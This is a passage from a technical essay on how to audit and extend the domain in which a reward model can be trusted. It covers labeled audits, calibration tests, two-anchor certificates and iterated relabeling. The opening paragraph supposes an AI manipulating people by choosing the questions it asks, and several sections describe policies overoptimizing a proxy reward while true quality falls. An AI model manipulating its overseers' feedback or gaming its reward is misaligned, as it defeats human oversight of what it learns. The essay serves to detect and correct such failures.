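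All four positions allow for asking people what they prefer, which works well if they have a stable preference that the data missed. A person shown Alice's new map, for example, would say to avoid the lava. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes how asking can fail. If an AI can predict that one question will lead people to endorse one reward and another question will lead them to endorse the opposite, it chooses its own goal when it chooses which question to ask. The essay suggests training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but says a sufficiently powerful AI would probably be able to influence how people label those examples too.

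Annotators already give different answers when the same question is worded differently, so this problem doesn't depend on a powerful AI. Before counting a reward model's disagreement with a label as an error, a developer should find out whether the same people would give the same label again. If they wouldn't, the case belongs outside the stated domain, even if the reward model predicts their first answer correctly.

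## Checking the domain with fresh labels and outside judges

Reward models that share an error can agree perfectly, so testing a claimed domain of validity requires evidence from outside them. Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor, which can be a human label, an exact verifier such as a math answer key, or a judge not used in training. Developers can use anchors to find where a reward model's error exceeds the stated tolerance, and then try to extend the domain.

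### Auditing along the path of optimization

The answers that most need labels are those that optimization selects, because the reward model is most likely to overrate them. For best-of-N, an audit could have five steps:

1. Set the tolerance in advance, for example that annotators reject at most 10% of the selected answers.
2. Take new prompts and draw answers to them from the policy.
3. Pick the highest-scoring answer for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the largest N planned.
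4. Have annotators judge these winners without seeing N or the scores.
5. Find the largest N up to which the error stays within the tolerance.

A developer can measure the reward model's accuracy on high-scoring answers by having annotators compare pairs of them and counting how often the model ranks the preferred answer higher. The developer can use the same comparisons to check whether the model's predicted probabilities are still calibrated.

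In the earlier example, a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly and gives the remaining, worthless one a very high score. A sample of 400 random answers would contain no worthless answer 67% of the time. But when the winner is the highest-scoring of N = 500 answers, 39% of winners are worthless, so a sample of ten labeled winners would include at least one worthless answer 99% of the time.

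If a developer doubles N between audits, the share of unacceptable winners can at most double. Going from N to 2N multiplies the best-of-N density, N·u^(N−1), by 2u^N, which is never more than 2 because u is at most 1. If 4% of winners are unacceptable at N = 64, at most 8% are at N = 128. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so the developer has to label answers from closely spaced checkpoints and accept some risk between them.

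In an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating by the judge it was training against rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502. If both ratings use the usual Elo scale, the training judge would prefer the later policy to the earlier one 72% of the time, and the gold judge would prefer it 15% of the time. The gold judge is also a model, so human raters may not see the same decline.

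*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a run that rewarded answers for matching the majority of the policy's own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, but the average reward kept rising, so monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed the decline.

The prompts in an audit should resemble those in the intended use. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models' accuracy on the training prompts helped predict which model would produce the better policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less useful and even correlated negatively with the results.

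### How many labels an audit needs

If a reward model agrees with annotators on 70% of n labeled pairs, the 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

to each side. With 400 labels this is 4.5 points, and halving it takes 1,600 labels. Comparing two checkpoints is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. With 400 labels at each, the interval for the difference is about 6.4 points either way, so a fall from 70% to 65% could easily go undetected. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints usually narrows the interval.

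Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. With ten independent 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value. A developer can use 99.5% intervals instead, which extend 6.4 points to each side with 400 labels.

Annotator mistakes make a decline in the reward model's accuracy harder to detect. Suppose annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time, the reward model does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. If the reward model's accuracy drops to 80%, agreement drops only to 68%. Detecting this decline takes more than four times as many labels as it would with perfect annotators. If annotators and the reward model share a bias, such as one toward long answers, their agreement overstates the reward model's accuracy.

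Detectors of unfamiliar or uncertain answers can help developers decide which answers to label. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a random audit needs no correct model of the judges' errors. However, the developer must know each answer's probability of selection, and every probability must be above zero. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 winners. Annotators check 200 flagged winners and reject 80, then check 200 of the others and reject 10. The raw rejection rate is 22.5%, but flagged winners make up half the sample and only 5% of all winners. Weighting each group by its share of all winners gives 5% × 40% + 95% × 5% = 6.75%.

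An audit can still miss rare failures. If 400 randomly chosen winners include no dangerous answer, the true rate could be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that writes 100,000 answers would produce about 750 dangerous ones.

### Testing a new policy against an old calibration

Labels go further when a developer uses them to correct a judge's scores. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, first fit a function f that predicts the label from the judge's score, using answers from a starting policy. For each new policy, they label a small sample and calculate the average of

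label − f(score)

If f still works on average for the new policy, the result should be close to zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate or decline to report the policy's absolute quality.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. The calibration carried over to a near-copy of the starting policy, a stronger model and a version with different instructions. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions. All five policies answered the same prompts, so a check for unfamiliar prompts would have missed this failure.

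An unhelpful policy is a fairly easy case, and the labels came from GPT-5, not people. An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel, such as underrating ordinary answers and overrating the best-scoring ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average separately in each tenth of the score range. That would be especially useful for a policy under optimization, because its answers score mostly near the top of the range.

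Landesberg and Narayan found that reusing an old policy's answers was a poor way to evaluate new policies. They gave more weight to the answers that each new policy was likely to generate. Even with calibrated scores and stabilized weights, this method ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 94% for calibrated scores on new answers. The old policy had rarely generated the kinds of answers that were common from the new ones.

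### A reward checked at every step

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) could check every answer in a training run because their tasks were math problems with answer keys. Their reward is the probability that an answer is correct, as estimated by a language model with about 26 billion parameters that doesn't see the key. They calibrated it on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and then left it unchanged.

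They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps of 256 answers each. They also checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key but did not use the results in training. Throughout the run, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used ordinary next-word probabilities from the same underlying model. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training on the answer key (76.9%). Training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

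This is good evidence that the run stayed within the reward's domain. Ten steps provide 2,560 checked answers, enough to measure the gap to within about one point if the answers are independent. But it was a single run with a small policy and a much larger judge built by the researchers' own company. The run was also short, at a hundred steps. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rewards based on a policy's own outputs collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Those rewards work differently, so this is only a reason to run the audit for longer.

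Agnihotri and Kapoor also found cases where the calibration failed. When they trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly got wrong at the start, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On code written by other models, answers with a raw probability above 0.9 were correct 74% of the time. Refitting the calibration with 100 labeled code answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. A domain statement for this reward should therefore specify problem difficulty as well as subject. For open-ended writing, an equally complete audit would take 25,600 human judgments.

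### Noise that looks like a shared error

Most measures of quality are noisier than an answer key, and a developer can easily mistake their noise for an error shared by all the reward models. As before, write a judge's score as q + b + e, where q is the answer's quality, b the judge's constant for the prompt and e its error. Suppose the anchor gives q + η, where η is noise. Subtracting the anchor from the score gives

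(q + b + e) − (q + η) = b + e − η

The same −η appears in the calculation for every judge. If an annotator underrates an answer by one point, every judge seems to overrate it by one more point, just as if they had a common-mode error. Afrin and Shihab show that when the noise is independent of the judges' errors,

estimated variance of the ensemble's error = true variance + Var(η)

Disagreement between the judges doesn't change, because it is calculated without the anchor.

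A second anchor with independent noise solves this problem. The developer calculates the ensemble's error once with each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results. Leaving out the constant b, this is

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e)

because the remaining terms average to zero. In a simulation with four judges, the true variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625. One anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

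The anchors' mistakes have to be independent of each other and of the judges' errors. If the two anchors share a mistake, it adds its variance to the estimate. If an anchor shares a mistake with the judges, the estimate is too low, which is more dangerous. For example, human raters who like long answers could hide a reward model's bias toward length. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate learned judge.

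### What the certificate guarantees

Afrin and Shihab use the two anchors to derive a certificate for choosing the best-scoring of K answers:

1. The developer fixes the type of prompt, the range of the scores and the rule for combining the judges before looking at the audit data.
2. For each of m prompts, the developer draws two answers and calculates how much the ensemble's error differs between them, once with each anchor. Taking the difference removes the constant for the prompt.
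3. The developer multiplies the two differences for each prompt. Half the average product estimates the variance of the error.
4. The developer adds a margin for sampling error and calculates a bound from the variance, the score range and K.

At a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, the winner's score then overstates its quality by no more than this bound, apart from the constant for the prompt. A similar bound limits how much worse the winner is than the best of the K answers. The errors don't have to be normally distributed. The confidence level applies on average across prompts of the stated type. The K answers must come from the same distribution as the audited ones, so the certificate no longer applies if training changes the policy.

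The real-model test used grade-school math problems, with the answer key as one anchor and a separate reward model as the other. The audit used 80 pairs of answers, with scores from 0 to 1. The median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of judges, rules and K, the bound equaled the largest error possible, so the certificate was valid but useless. Afrin and Shihab calculate that about 100,000 pairs would reduce the margin to the size of the variance.

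Even that would not be enough with these settings. For K = 32 and a variance of exactly 0.017, their tightest formula gives a bound of 2.9, although no error can exceed 2. The problem is again rare, large errors. A variance of 0.017 could mean that 0.4% of answers have an error of 2, in which case about 13% of sets of 32 would contain such an answer. A developer can't rule this out by measuring the variance, however precisely.

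Suitable anchors were harder to find outside math. Two separate reward models' scores had a rank correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, compared with 0.42 on math problems. If both had measured the same quality with independent noise, the correlation would have been positive. The two-anchor method has worked in simulation, but nobody has shown that it works on the open-ended tasks where developers most need reward models.

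### Relabeling and retraining

Once an audit has found the boundary, a developer can try to move it by labeling the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the latest policy's answers for each of 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

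In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage came from four times as much data. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also greatly improved on the first round, so recent labels help even without more data.

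The improvement leveled off after about three rounds. This fits a calculation by Gao and colleagues in which k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the gain. The second round would add 0.69 βd, the third 0.41 βd and the fourth 0.29 βd. The comparison is loose because Gao and colleagues assume that one policy continues through all the rounds, while Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting from the original policy each time.

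Some overoptimization remained after four rounds. At high divergence, the distribution of the reward model's scores moved away from that of the gold scores in every round, and the averages did not fully show this. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a retrained reward model. A developer who finds the boundary after the policy has overoptimized should therefore resume training from an earlier checkpoint.

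*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found a benefit from retraining during reinforcement learning. On a summarization task, its method matched standard training until the first retraining, after 100,000 samples, then improved significantly while standard training stagnated. Retraining is an ongoing expense, though, and Liu and colleagues count long-term maintenance among the costs of using reward models.

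### Choosing the most informative question

Relabeling covers whatever the policy happens to write, but a developer can also look for the question that would reveal the most. Active inverse reward design, by Mindermann and colleagues, asks a designer to choose between candidate reward functions and treats each choice as evidence about the true reward. It selects the question with the largest value of

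uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the true reward were known

Suppose the algorithm assigns each of two answers a probability of 0.5. The answer provides one bit of information if the designer is certain which option they prefer, and none if they are indifferent and answer at random. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the designer is certain, the answer provides 0.47 bits on average. The second term therefore steers the algorithm away from questions that are uncertain only because the answers are noisy.

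In one example, Alice designs a reward for an agent that buys flights. She penalizes price and stops but forgets overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picks one in training. The algorithm offers her two rewards, one that would make the agent buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Her original reward could not have revealed this, because it showed only which flight she considered best.

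Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-shopping task and a grid navigation task, using simulated designers, 20 questions and 100 test environments. Choosing questions by expected information led to better decisions than choosing them at random or using ordinary inverse reward design, and it often recovered the true reward. But the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so it would not help with the earlier lava example unless someone added lava to the map.

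*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested a related method with real people. Participants designed a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm inferred a common reward from them. This took 51.4% less time on average than designing a single reward for all the environments, and the resulting choices lost 69.8% less reward in new environments. In the grid-world study, the researchers showed participants the behavior they wanted, so the study tested how well people can express a given goal, not how well they can work out their own preferences.

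Evidence on choosing what to label for language models is mixed. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Afrin and Shihab trained policies on the prompts their judges disagreed about most. Over three training runs, these policies scored 0.023 higher on average than policies trained on random prompts, but this difference is inconclusive (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069).

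### What to do at the boundary

The simplest response is to stop at the largest N or the last checkpoint at which the audit was within the tolerance. Stopping somewhat early usually reduces quality only slightly, because the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured are broad.

Another option is to defer doubtful answers to a person. In the example with 10,000 winners, sending the 500 flagged ones to reviewers would leave an error rate of 5% among the rest, down from 6.75% overall. The improvement is modest because most bad answers are not flagged. Afrin and Shihab warn that deferring only the answers on which judges disagree misses the mistakes that all the judges make. Deferring also becomes impractical during training, when a policy may write thousands of answers per step.

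If people have a settled preference about the new cases, the developer can gather more labels. A small number of labels may be more useful for correcting the scores than for proving them reliable. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied 448 transfers of language-model judges from one subject to another. Its certificate for a safe transfer was valid but needed many labels. Rescaling the judge's confidence with 16 labels from the new subject gave the best results. The developer still has to set some labels aside for the next audit, because labels used to correct a reward model can't also test it independently.
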